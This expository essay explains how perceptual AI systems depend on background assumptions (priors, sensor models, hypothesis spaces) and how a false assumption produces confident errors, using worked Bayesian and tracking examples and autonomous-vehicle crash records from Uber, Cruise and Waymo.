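# Can an artificial perceptual agent revise its background assumptions, and how does this affect its reliability?

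## What an artificial perceiver takes for granted

A perceptual agent is a system that infers the state of its surroundings from sensor input and then acts on the result or answers questions about it. Examples include driving software that locates nearby cars from camera images, filters that turn radar echoes into an aircraft's track, and vision-language models, which are neural networks that answer written questions about pictures. All of them rely on background assumptions, meaning anything the inference depends on that the current sensor input does not establish, such as that light usually comes from above or that the camera lens is clean. Engineers write some of these assumptions into the program as explicit numbers. Many others were never written down and come from the training data or the format of the output.

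Usually the assumptions are true and nobody notices them. When one is false, the agent can be wrong even though its input looks normal. Whether the agent can find and correct the false assumption itself, and whether doing so makes it more reliable, depends largely on the kind of assumption.

### Why the image is not enough

The chapter *Perception as construction of the world* compares vision to being told that two numbers add up to 10 and having to say what they are. They could be 5 and 5, or 7 and 3, and the sum alone can't settle it. Similarly, the brightness of a pixel depends on the object's shape and material, the lighting and the viewpoint, but the camera records only their combined effect. Perception has to work backwards from the image to the scene, and many scenes produce the same image. For example, according to *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and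 Yuille, 2004), a curved line on the retina fits a strongly curved cylinder seen from high up, a flatter one seen from lower down, or a hollow one seen from another viewpoint.

Shading gives the clearest example. *Shading Beats Binocular Disparity in Depth from Luminance Gradients* notes that a hemisphere that bulges towards you and is lit from one side looks the same as a hollow one lit from the opposite side. If a matte surface has horizontal slope p and vertical slope q, the direction it faces is proportional to (−p, −q, 1). When the light comes from (a, b, c), the surface's brightness is proportional to −pa − qb + c, divided by a length that depends only on p² and q². Turning the surface inside out changes p and q to −p and −q, and moving the light to the opposite side changes a and b to −a and −b. The products pa and qb stay the same, as does the length, so every pixel keeps its brightness.

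*Self-calibrating Photometric Stereo by Neural Inverse Rendering* (2022) describes a network that recovers shape and lighting together. When it started from random light directions, it sometimes produced an inside-out surface. In one such run, the surface directions were off by 91 degrees on average and the light directions by 55, yet the image it reconstructed from them was almost identical to the real one, so comparing the two images would not have revealed the error. Starting from a rough estimate of the light directions fixed the problem.

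Real scenes also contain glossy highlights, cast shadows and repeated textures, which remove many of these ambiguities, as Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024) acknowledge in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*. But each extra cue requires its own assumption. For example, a dark area is evidence about the light only if it is a shadow and not dark paint. A system without any assumptions could at best list every scene compatible with its input, which would not help a robot decide where to step.

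In the 1860s, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described human vision as unconscious inference, in which built-in knowledge of the world automatically resolves ambiguities in what the eye receives.

### Bayes' rule, and a bump that may be a dent

The standard way to make this precise is Bayes' rule. Write S for a state of the scene and I for the image. Then

p(S | I) = p(I | S) × p(S) / p(I).

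The probability of a scene given the image equals the likelihood, p(I | S), times the prior, p(S), divided by p(I). The likelihood is the probability that such a scene would produce this image, the prior is the probability of the scene before the image arrived, and p(I) is the overall probability of the image. Because p(I) is the same for every candidate scene, the textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* advises ignoring it when the aim is only to compare candidates.

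Suppose a small round patch, bright at the top and dark at the bottom, is either a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose also that bumps and dents are equally common, that the system assigns a prior probability of 0.95 to light from above, and that shape is independent of lighting.

| Scene | Prior | Probability of "bright at the top" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 1 | 0.475 |
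| Bump, light from below | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, light from above | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, light from below | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 1 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 0.5, which is p(I), so the probability of a bump is 0.475 / 0.5, or 0.95. This is the same as the system's prior probability for the light. The image rules out two of the four rows but does not distinguish between the other two, so all of the system's confidence comes from the prior.

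If the same system is in a room where the only lamp stands on the floor, every patch that is bright at the top is a dent. The system outputs "bump" for each of them, with probability 0.95, and is wrong each time. Looking at more patches doesn't help. Because bumps and dents are equally common, half of all patches are bright at the top whether the light comes from above or below, so a thousand patches carry no more information about the light's direction than one does.

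The arithmetic is correct, and no other rule would do better on these patches across all the places where the light comes from above 95 times in 100. Kersten and colleagues make the same point about what they call an ideal observer, which makes the best guesses averaged over all inputs but can still suffer illusions on particular ones. They add that the best decision also depends on the consequences of errors. A walking robot might sensibly step around a patch that has a 5% chance of being a hole. That would make the robot safer on the floor-lit side of the building, though it would still be wrong about the dents.

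### Where the assumptions sit

The 0.95 is an assumption in the prior, and some engineers set such numbers or preferences by hand. *Computational Model for Human 3D Shape Perception From a Single Specular Image* describes a vision model that decides between bump and dent in this way, by imposing a preference for light from above. People have the preference too. *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity* reports that it was centred almost directly overhead and was broad, about 69 degrees wide at half its height. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) showed in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* that experience can shift it.

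A trained network can have a prior for light from above even if no line of code specifies it. Yu and Smith (2021), in *Outdoor inverse rendering from a single image using multiview self-supervision*, gave a network trained on outdoor scenes a picture of plates in different orientations. The output was all bumps in one orientation and all dents in another, and both times the network estimated that the light came from above. Han and colleagues tested several shape-estimating systems on a picture of bumps lit from below. Marigold and Wonder3D, both built on the image generator Stable Diffusion, returned dents, while Depth Anything, trained on 62 million images, returned bumps. So the prior differs from one network to the next, and a user cannot guess it from the size of the training set.

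Han and colleagues also showed how such a preference can come from the training images. They trained two copies of a small network on the same shapes. For one copy they spread the lighting directions evenly, and for the other they lit 80% of the images from above. On an ambiguous test picture, the first copy gave a fairly even mix of bumps and dents over 50 runs, while the second favoured the interpretation that fits light from above. This is only one test picture, but both copies were trained on the same shapes, so the lighting probably explains the difference.

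A network's weights encode regularities in pictures, which need not be laws of optics. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 image and video generators on rendered scenes in which an object's shadows, reflections or lighting had been mirrored so that they no longer matched the rest of the scene. The more unnatural people found a change, the higher the generators' prediction error tended to be, with a correlation of up to 0.64. But removing a shadow entirely could lower the error, even though it made the scene physically wrong.

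Another assumption is the sensor model, the assumed relation between a state of the world and the readings it produces, including noise. In the worked example, the sensor model is the column of ones and zeros, which assumes that a bump lit from above always looks bright at the top. A dent with a white upper half would violate this model. Glass violates the sensor models of many robots. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Scene, Two Depths* that an ultrasonic sensor can measure the distance to a pane, while the laser pulses that lidar uses to measure distance may pass through it. If they do, a robot whose sensor model treats every lidar return as the nearest solid surface will map a closed glass door as an open doorway. In tracking filters, engineers write the sensor model as an equation with a noise term, so they can inspect it. A network trained to go straight from image to answer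 learns the sensor model and the prior together, and usually nobody can identify either one separately.

The hypothesis space is the set of possibilities a system can represent. Most networks that estimate depth from a single image output one distance per pixel, which builds in the assumption that each line of sight meets one surface. When a garden is seen through a window, both the distance to the glass and the distance to the garden are correct, but the network can output only one. Xu and colleagues collected 3,161 photographs of transparent scenes and marked two points in each. In 1,378 of them, the point that is nearer on the glass is farther in the background, so no single depth map can order the points correctly for both surfaces. On those photographs, the large version of Depth Anything V2 tuned for indoor use ordered the points correctly for the glass 70% of the time, while the version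 tuned for outdoor use did so only 36% of the time. Each network had learned a convention in training for which surface's depth to output.

The network sometimes still contains information about the other surface. Without changing the weights, Xu and colleagues gave the general version of the same network a copy of each picture in which only edges and fine detail stood out. Agreement with the glass on those pictures fell from 65% to 16%, and the network's output mostly matched the background instead. The method is impractical for a robot because it fails for other networks and on some textured glass, and it requires labelled examples to tell which output belongs to which surface. But the result suggests that part of the limitation lies in the output format.

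For revision, the most important difference is between a prior and a hypothesis space. A system whose prior gives light from below a probability of 0.05 can revise that estimate when it detects the floor lamp. If the engineers had fixed the light overhead and included no variable for its direction, the probability of light from below would in effect be zero. No evidence could then raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

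The broadest assumption is that the conditions of use resemble those of training. Engineers call a failure of this assumption distribution shift, as when a network trained on streets in daylight is used in fog. The assumption is almost never written in the program; it is implicit in the decision to use the network somewhere. Early networks for single-image depth generalised poorly outside their training domains, according to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), and newer ones learn from tens of millions of images. Training on so many images makes fewer scenes unfamiliar, but the newer networks still rely on the assumption. A mismatch between training and use is a reason to suspect a network's answer, but it does not prove the answer wrong. Yu and Smith's outdoor network, for example, still recovered meaningful shapes from pictures quite unlike its training data.

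### Who does the revising

"The system revised its assumption" can describe three quite different events, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A running system can revise its assumptions without changes to its program or weights. Han and colleagues built a modest example, a program that estimates a light direction separately for each small region of a picture, finds the direction that most regions support, and turns bumps into dents, or the reverse, in the regions that disagree. A picture of four shapes has sixteen possible readings if each shape can flip independently, but only two if they share a light. The program changes its interpretation of a region in response to the rest of the picture. It cannot revise the rule that one light dominates, because it does not represent that rule as something that might be false.

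A learning process can revise a network's background assumptions by changing its weights. For the network that saw 80% of its images lit from above, retraining on evenly lit images would correct the assumption. Learning usually happens before use, but it can also continue during use, and then the distinction between the learning process and the running system is partly a matter of convention. The distinction is still useful because a change in the weights affects how the system processes every later input.

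Engineers can revise an artificial perceiver's background assumptions by rewriting the system. Wen and colleagues, whose work Xu and colleagues cite, made training data with several surfaces per line of sight and retrained depth networks to predict each surface separately. This removes the assumption that each line of sight meets only one surface. But people noticed the problem, designed the remedy and decided when to apply it, so the work is very weak evidence that an artificial agent can revise its own assumptions.

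### What "reliable" means

Reliability has three parts, and a revision can improve one while damaging another. Accuracy is how often the system is right. Calibration is how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 95 of every 100 answers given with probability 0.95 should be correct. The third part is whether the system signals when it should not be trusted, so that a fallback can take over, such as stopping, abstaining or handing control to a person.

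Where the light comes from above 95% of the time, the bump-and-dent system is accurate and well calibrated. In the room with the floor lamp, it gets every such patch wrong while still assigning its answers a probability of 0.95. It gives no warning in either place. The program is the same in both, so a reliability figure means little without a description of the conditions. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. A useless system that ignored the light and always answered "bump, probability 0.5" would be perfectly calibrated in both places.

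Removing an assumption can also reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues trained their network once on ordinary patches, most of which bulge outwards, and once with an inside-out copy of each interior patch added, so that bumps and hollows were equally common. For each of four ambiguous pictures, the second version split its answers more evenly between the two correct shapes. But its error was higher on photographs of six out of seven real objects. Han and colleagues suspect this is because the second version had more possibilities to search through.

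## How an unexamined assumption leads to confident error

The bump-and-dent system did not become more confident in its wrong answers when it looked at more patches in the room with the floor lamp. A false assumption can do more damage in tracking filters and driving software, which combine readings over time, because each new reading can make the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

### A tracker that takes its target to be stationary

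Suppose a tracker measures an object's position along a straight line once a second. Each reading is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so about two thirds of the readings fall within a metre of the true position. The tracker's designer assumed that the object does not move. If so, the best estimate is the average of all the readings so far, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The standard deviation of an average of n independent readings is

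1 m / √n

and the tracker reports this as its own error. After 100 readings it reports 0.1 m.

Now suppose the object drifts from zero at 0.1 m per second, reaching 10 m after 100 seconds. The readings were centred on 0.1 m, 0.2 m and so on up to 10 m, so their average is about 5.05 m. The tracker therefore gives the position as 5.05 m with a stated error of 0.1 m, but it is about 5 m off. After n readings, its estimate lags behind the object by 0.05 × (n − 1) metres. The last column below combines this lag with the noise that remains in the average.

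| Readings | Error the tracker reports | Lag behind the object | Typical actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 0 m | 1.00 m |
| 6 | 0.41 m | 0.25 m | 0.48 m |
| 25 | 0.20 m | 1.20 m | 1.22 m |
| 100 | 0.10 m | 4.95 m | 4.95 m |
| 400 | 0.05 m | 19.95 m | 19.95 m |

The actual error falls to about half a metre after six readings. Every later reading makes the estimate worse, while the error the tracker reports continues to shrink. After 100 readings, the actual error is about fifty times the reported one.

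The tracker calculates its reported error from the number of readings and the sensor's noise, without using the readings themselves. After 100 readings of any object, whether a parked car or a passing train, it would report an error of 0.1 m. That figure is correct if the object is stationary, but the tracker cannot represent the possibility that it is moving.

The readings do contain evidence of the problem. An average can be computed step by step:

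new estimate = old estimate + (1/n) × (new reading − old estimate)

When the 100th reading arrives, the old estimate is about 5 m and the reading is about 10 m. If the object were stationary, a gap of 5 m would occur less than once in a million readings. The tracker divides the gap by 100 and moves its estimate by 5 cm. A program that tested these gaps, which engineers call innovations, could have raised an alarm much earlier, but this one treats each as noise.

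The designer could fix the tracker by having it estimate the object's speed as well, fitting a straight line to the readings. After 100 readings, the error in the estimated current position would be about 0.2 m, and the tracker would now report that error correctly. This is twice the old figure because the same readings are used to estimate two quantities instead of one. If the object is standing still, the change doubles the error with no benefit, so the original assumption was reasonable for objects such as parked cars. The new tracker also assumes constant speed, and would fail in the same way on an object that brakes.

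### The least bad hypothesis

A system that uses Bayes' rule gives each of its hypotheses a probability after taking the data into account, and these probabilities are called the posterior. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, a growing number of observations confines the posterior to a particular set of hypotheses. The set depends on the model, on which hypotheses the prior allowed, and on how the observations really arise. If the model is correct, the set contains only the true hypothesis. If the truth is outside the hypothesis space, the probabilities must still add up to 1, so they end up on something false.

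They end up on whatever predicts the observations least badly. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved this for a broad class of models, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of an observation x and q(x) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

D = Σ p(x) × log [p(x) / q(x)]

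where the sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and it grows as the hypothesis predicts worse. The posterior concentrates near the hypotheses for which D is smallest, even if D is far from zero for all of them.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a roadside system can represent only cars and bicycles, and in each lidar sweep it checks only whether the object's outline is narrow. A car looks narrow in 10% of sweeps and a bicycle in 60%. The object is a pedestrian, who looks narrow in 40%. Each narrow outline multiplies the odds of "bicycle" against "car" by 0.6 / 0.1, or 6, and each wide one multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

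In 20 sweeps, the person typically produces 8 narrow outlines and 12 wide ones. Multiplying the factors gives odds of about 100 to 1 for "bicycle", so a system that began with even odds now gives "bicycle" a probability of 99%. After 40 sweeps with the same proportions, the odds are about 10,000 to 1. There is no bicycle, and the system has applied Bayes' rule correctly at every step. The difference between the divergences, 0.08 for "bicycle" and 0.31 for "car", sets the rate at which the odds grow.

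"Least bad" here means only that the hypothesis predicts the observations better than the alternatives do. The system ranks "bicycle" highest because of the outlines, but a car that has to avoid the object must predict where it will be in three seconds, and cyclists and pedestrians move differently. The hypothesis that best fits the sensor data can therefore be a poor guide to what the agent should do.

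The posterior does not always settle, either. Berk's set can contain more than one hypothesis, and he gave an example in which the posterior never converges within it. In the invented case, this happens if the person looks narrow in about 31% of sweeps. "Car" and "bicycle" then predict equally badly, so the evidence favours neither in the long run, and the odds drift back and forth by chance. After 100 sweeps, the odds are more likely than not to exceed 1,000 to 1 in one direction or the other. Further sweeps can reverse them, so the system would be almost certain of one false answer and then, some time later, of the other. A later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970), gives conditions under which the posterior does converge on a single hypothesis, again without assuming that the model is correct.

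These results apply to observations from a source that does not change, so they do not cover the drifting object, which is a worse case. The stationary position that best fits the readings is the midpoint of the object's path so far. That midpoint moves at half the object's speed, so the tracker converges on a position that falls further and further behind the object.

Driving software is much more complicated than one application of Bayes' rule, and no theorem of this kind describes it directly. But accident and recall records sometimes show in detail what a car's software predicted an object would do and how the object's actual behavior differed.

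### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with lidar, radar, cameras and its own experimental driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

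Uber's software first classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It used the class to help assign the object a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's tracking history, the record of where it had been.

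If the class changed, however, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. The software assigned no goal to an object in the class "other", so it assumed the object was standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use measured speed to predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

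It never classified the woman as one. The NTSB's timeline, slightly shortened, runs as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and staying put |
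| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the pedestrian, roughly 350 feet away. She was walking across the road from the car's left to its right, but for the next four seconds the software switched between two wrong predictions. It kept changing its classification of her, and after most changes it had no earlier positions to work with, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

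The first of these predictions is the same as the tracker's assumption, but it arose because Uber's software discarded old readings, whereas the tracker gave them too much weight. A straight line through her recorded positions would have pointed into the car's lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. That would have made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking towards that side. By 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber's design allowed. The engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before the car could respond to such an emergency, because they were worried about false alarms and expected the operator to take over. The software was designed not to brake hard when it could no longer prevent a collision, even to make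 the impact less severe. So when the delay ended, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The false predictions were only part of the reason she died. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also set Volvo's automatic braking to switch off whenever the experimental software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system active, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The fallback therefore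 also relied on an unsafe assumption, that a person would be watching when perception failed.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians, and their training prepared them for it. But the software could not use this evidence to change its own list of goals, and the engineers had not yet changed the list themselves.

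The NTSB is less clear about why the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. In one passage of its report, it attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, which would mean an assumption about location influenced the classification. In another, it cites the general difficulty of identifying objects. If the second explanation is right, better recognition alone might have been enough to fix the problem. A steady "pedestrian" label would at least have allowed the old software to predict a crossing from her measured speed.

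Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then its engineers had added mid-block crossing to the software's list of possible pedestrian goals. They had also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking system on.

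Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The company reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking in time to prevent the collision. This is good evidence that the new version as a whole would have handled this event, but weaker evidence for any single change. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version contained other changes too, and Uber had planned some of the changes before the crash. The engineers also knew in advance which event their software had to handle.

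### San Francisco, March 2023: a bus that bends

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, meaning it had two sections connected by a flexible joint. The official record is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

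The bus was pulling out from a stop ahead of the car, and the software at first detected both the front and rear sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section completely hid the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward with the traffic and that the rear section would follow it. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car responded to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear, so it braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph.

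The back of an articulated bus follows the front, and a system without this assumption would mispredict such buses on every bend. The mistake was to assume that the front was still moving once it was out of the car's view. The rear section was in full view and slowing down, which was evidence about the front as well because the two sections are connected, but the software used that connection only to predict the rear's motion from the front's.

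The recall report also states that the error could occur only if the software had first detected both sections. A car that arrived a few seconds later and detected only the rear section would not have met this condition, and would presumably have braked for it. The additional information made the car less safe because an assumption about the hidden section determined how the software used it.

Nobody was hurt. Cruise described the damage to its car as minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate. Cruise's engineers updated the whole fleet on 25 March, two days after the collision, and the company recalled the earlier software, which had been running on 300 vehicles. Cruise said tests showed that the problem would not recur after the update, but in its account it did not explain what the engineers changed. That November the company filed another recall, which NHTSA's *PE23018 Close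 Resume* links to how its cars behaved after a collision.

Cruise called the bus error exceptionally rare, noting that its cars had driven over a million miles without a human driver and had never had another collision of this kind, and that similar crashes hardly ever occurred in simulation. But the recall report dates the faulty feature to a software release of 12 January 2023, so any miles driven before then are not evidence of how often it fails. Cruise's engineers had therefore introduced the faulty assumption only ten weeks before the collision, while revising the software.

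### Phoenix, December 2023: one pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, while the pickup stuck out into the traffic lane to its right. A car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

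A towed vehicle normally swings into line behind the vehicle pulling it, but the wheels on this pickup's rearmost axle were turned to one side, which held it at a constant angle. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to this persistent mismatch in orientation, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Neither account specifies what the software predicted. It most likely expected the pickup to fall in behind the tow truck, which would have moved the pickup out of the Waymo car's lane.

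If so, the pickup's motion contradicted the prediction the whole time. The pickup stayed at the same angle and in the same place relative to the tow truck, so a system that compared its predictions with what followed would have repeatedly found the same discrepancy. The records do not show whether Waymo's software made this comparison, but if it did, the result was not enough to prevent the collision.

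The second collision is more informative because the first did not change how the second Waymo car, which had the same software, interpreted the pickup. A person who had just hit a strangely towed truck would be careful around it afterwards and might warn others. Cars with identical software share their false assumptions, so their failures are not independent. A low average collision rate can conceal this. While the pickup was on the road, every Waymo car that approached it from behind in that lane was at risk.

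Neither car had a passenger, the relative speeds were low, and the damage was minor. Waymo's engineers developed a fix and began installing it on 20 December, nine days after the collisions. The last of the 444 affected vehicles received it on 12 January 2024. Waymo kept the service running throughout because it judged that its cars were extremely unlikely to meet such a combination of vehicles again. That decision may well have been sound, but it was made by people at Waymo. The cars had no way to restrict their own driving in response to finding that one of their assumptions was false.

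### Detecting an object is not enough

In all three cases, the car detected the object it hit. The radar in Tempe picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, the Cruise car had seen the whole bus, and Waymo's software must have detected the pickup, since it mispredicted the truck's motion. The errors were in the software's assumptions about the objects, chiefly about how they would move. Sharper cameras might have helped in Tempe by making the classification steadier, but they would have done little for the other two cars, which wrongly predicted the motion of vehicles already in view.

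According to the records, the cars drove as if the software's predictions were right until it was too late to avoid contact. The records do not give the probabilities the software assigned to those predictions, so they cannot establish that it was confident in the same sense as the tracker. In Tempe, the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, because the sensors were working and the program was running as designed.

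These cases are a poor basis for estimating how common such errors are. Investigators and regulators learn of a false assumption when it contributes to a crash, but a car that mispredicts a bus's movement at a safe distance leaves no public record. Much of the detail also comes from the companies, which have an interest in describing a fault as rare and already solved.

No general rule, such as "trust what you see over what you remember", covers all three repairs. That rule would have helped the Cruise car, whose software relied too heavily on a part of the bus it could no longer see. In Tempe, the software needed to rely more on the past, because the woman's earlier positions showed where she was going. The software in a recent Waymo crash needed to do so too. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls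 Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, passing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The software apparently assumed that an instruction lapses when the person who gave it is out of sight. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November 2026, almost six months after the crash.

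A system can detect an object correctly and still fail for reasons that have little to do with its assumptions about that object. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down, but did not always stop. The fault was at least partly in the choice of response, so changing the software's beliefs about water would not necessarily have helped.

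Repairs by engineers don't always work either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo updated its software in late 2025. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times, NHTSA began to investigate whether that update had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo reported that it had deployed the update.

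## Detecting that an assumption has failed

A program can detect a failure like the ones in Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix only if it stores its prediction, compares it with the next input, and has a rule for when the difference is too large. Tracking filters can do this with a short formula. A neural network that labels photographs usually doesn't predict its next input, so researchers have had to find other checks, which are less dependable.

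### Testing the innovation

An innovation of 5 metres is alarming if the sensor is usually accurate to 1 metre, and ordinary if it is accurate to 10. Engineers therefore square the innovation and divide it by the variance the system predicted for it. The result is the normalised innovation squared, or NIS:

NIS = (reading − predicted reading)² / S

The predicted variance, S, is the variance of the sensor noise plus the variance of the system's estimate. For the tracker that assumes its target is stationary, with 1 metre of sensor noise, S at the nth reading is 1 + 1/(n − 1).

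If every assumption is true and the noise is normally distributed, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The NIS then averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 3.84 is a common alarm threshold. When a sensor measures several quantities at once, S becomes a matrix and the 5% threshold rises to 5.99 for two quantities and 7.81 for three.

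Suppose the target drifts at 0.1 m per second, as before. The tracker predicts each reading from the average of the earlier ones, so at the nth reading the target is on average 0.05n metres ahead of the prediction. The average NIS is then 1 + (0.05n)² / S.

| Reading | Average NIS | Chance of exceeding 3.84 | Lag behind the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.2 | 8% | 0.45 m |
| 20th | 2.0 | 16% | 0.95 m |
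| 40th | 4.9 | 51% | 1.95 m |
| 60th | 9.9 | 84% | 2.95 m |
| 100th | 25.8 | over 99% | 4.95 m |

The test raises the alarm late, partly because the tracker keeps adjusting its estimate to the readings that contradict it. At the 40th reading, the object has moved 4 metres and the estimate has followed it about halfway, so only about half of the drift shows up in the innovation. The test has only an even chance of going off at that point. The tracker is already about 2 metres behind the object, but its own error estimate is 0.16 metres.

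An alarm at an early reading would also be weak evidence that an assumption has failed. Even when all its assumptions are true, a tracker exceeds the 3.84 threshold on about 5% of readings, and it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in the first 20.

Combining several readings makes the drift easier to detect. The sum of ten NIS values should exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. For the drifting target, the sum over readings 11 to 20 exceeds it about 31% of the time, compared with 16% for a test on the 20th reading alone. Dividing each of the ten innovations by its predicted standard deviation and averaging the results without squaring them works better still. A test on that average, with the same 5% rate of false alarms, detects the drift about 66% of the time. Squaring discards each innovation's sign, which is the best clue here because the object tends to be ahead of the prediction.

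But averaging the errors can miss an increase in sensor noise. If the sensor became three times noisier than the tracker assumed, errors in opposite directions would mostly cancel and the average would stay near zero, while the squared errors would reveal the problem at once. Choosing a test therefore means guessing how the model is likely to fail.

A sensor model that overstates the noise can also hide the drift. If the designer had set the noise to 5 metres instead of 1, then at the 100th reading S would be about 25 and the average squared innovation about 26. The NIS would be 1.03, almost exactly what a tracker produces when its assumptions hold. Over the first ten readings, the average NIS would be about 0.05, which is low enough to reveal the wrong noise setting, but only if the program also checks for very small values.

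Some false assumptions cannot be detected from the innovations. If a sensor always reads 3 metres too far, the tracker's predictions are also 3 metres too far, so the innovations stay centred on zero. In the room with the floor lamp, the bump-and-dent system's false assumption also produces no mismatch, because half of all patches are bright at the top, as the system predicts.

### Checking a model from outside

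Statisticians use a more general version of this test. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, separated two jobs, estimating quantities within a model and criticising the model itself. For criticism he used the predictive distribution, the probability that the whole model, including its prior, gives to each possible set of data y:

p(y) = Σ p(y | θ) × p(θ)

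where the sum runs over the hypotheses θ. The check asks how often data generated by the model would be at least as improbable as the data that actually arrived. If the answer is one time in a thousand, either something very unusual has happened or the model is wrong.

The roadside system that can represent only cars and bicycles shows how a predictive check differs from looking at the system's own probabilities. After 40 lidar sweeps of a pedestrian, 16 of which showed a narrow outline, the odds were about 10,000 to 1 for "bicycle" over "car". But a bicycle should look narrow in about 24 of 40 sweeps, and would look narrow in 16 or fewer less than 1% of the time. The posterior compares "bicycle" only with "car", so it can strongly favor "bicycle" even though the predictive check shows that "bicycle" fits the data poorly. After 100 sweeps, if the same proportion were narrow, a bicycle would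 produce so few narrow outlines less than once in 10,000 trials.

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, based a general view of statistics on such checks. They argued that Bayes' rule is useful for working out what follows from a model, but only moves probability among the hypotheses included in it. To find out whether the model itself is adequate, they recommended simulating data from the fitted model and looking for differences from the real data. This resembles testing a scientific theory more than updating a probability.

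A Bayesian could instead give the roadside system a third hypothesis, "something else", and this can work. Suppose "something else" has a prior probability of 1%, the other two hypotheses share the rest equally, and an unknown object is equally likely to have any rate of narrow outlines between 0 and 100%. The probability of "something else" is then about 9% after 40 sweeps and 89% after 100. This method requires someone to decide in advance that the unknown object would differ in its rate of narrow outlines. A predictive check doesn't require a description of the alternative, but someone still has to choose which feature of the data to check, and a failed check doesn't identify the object.

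### A robot that renders what it expects

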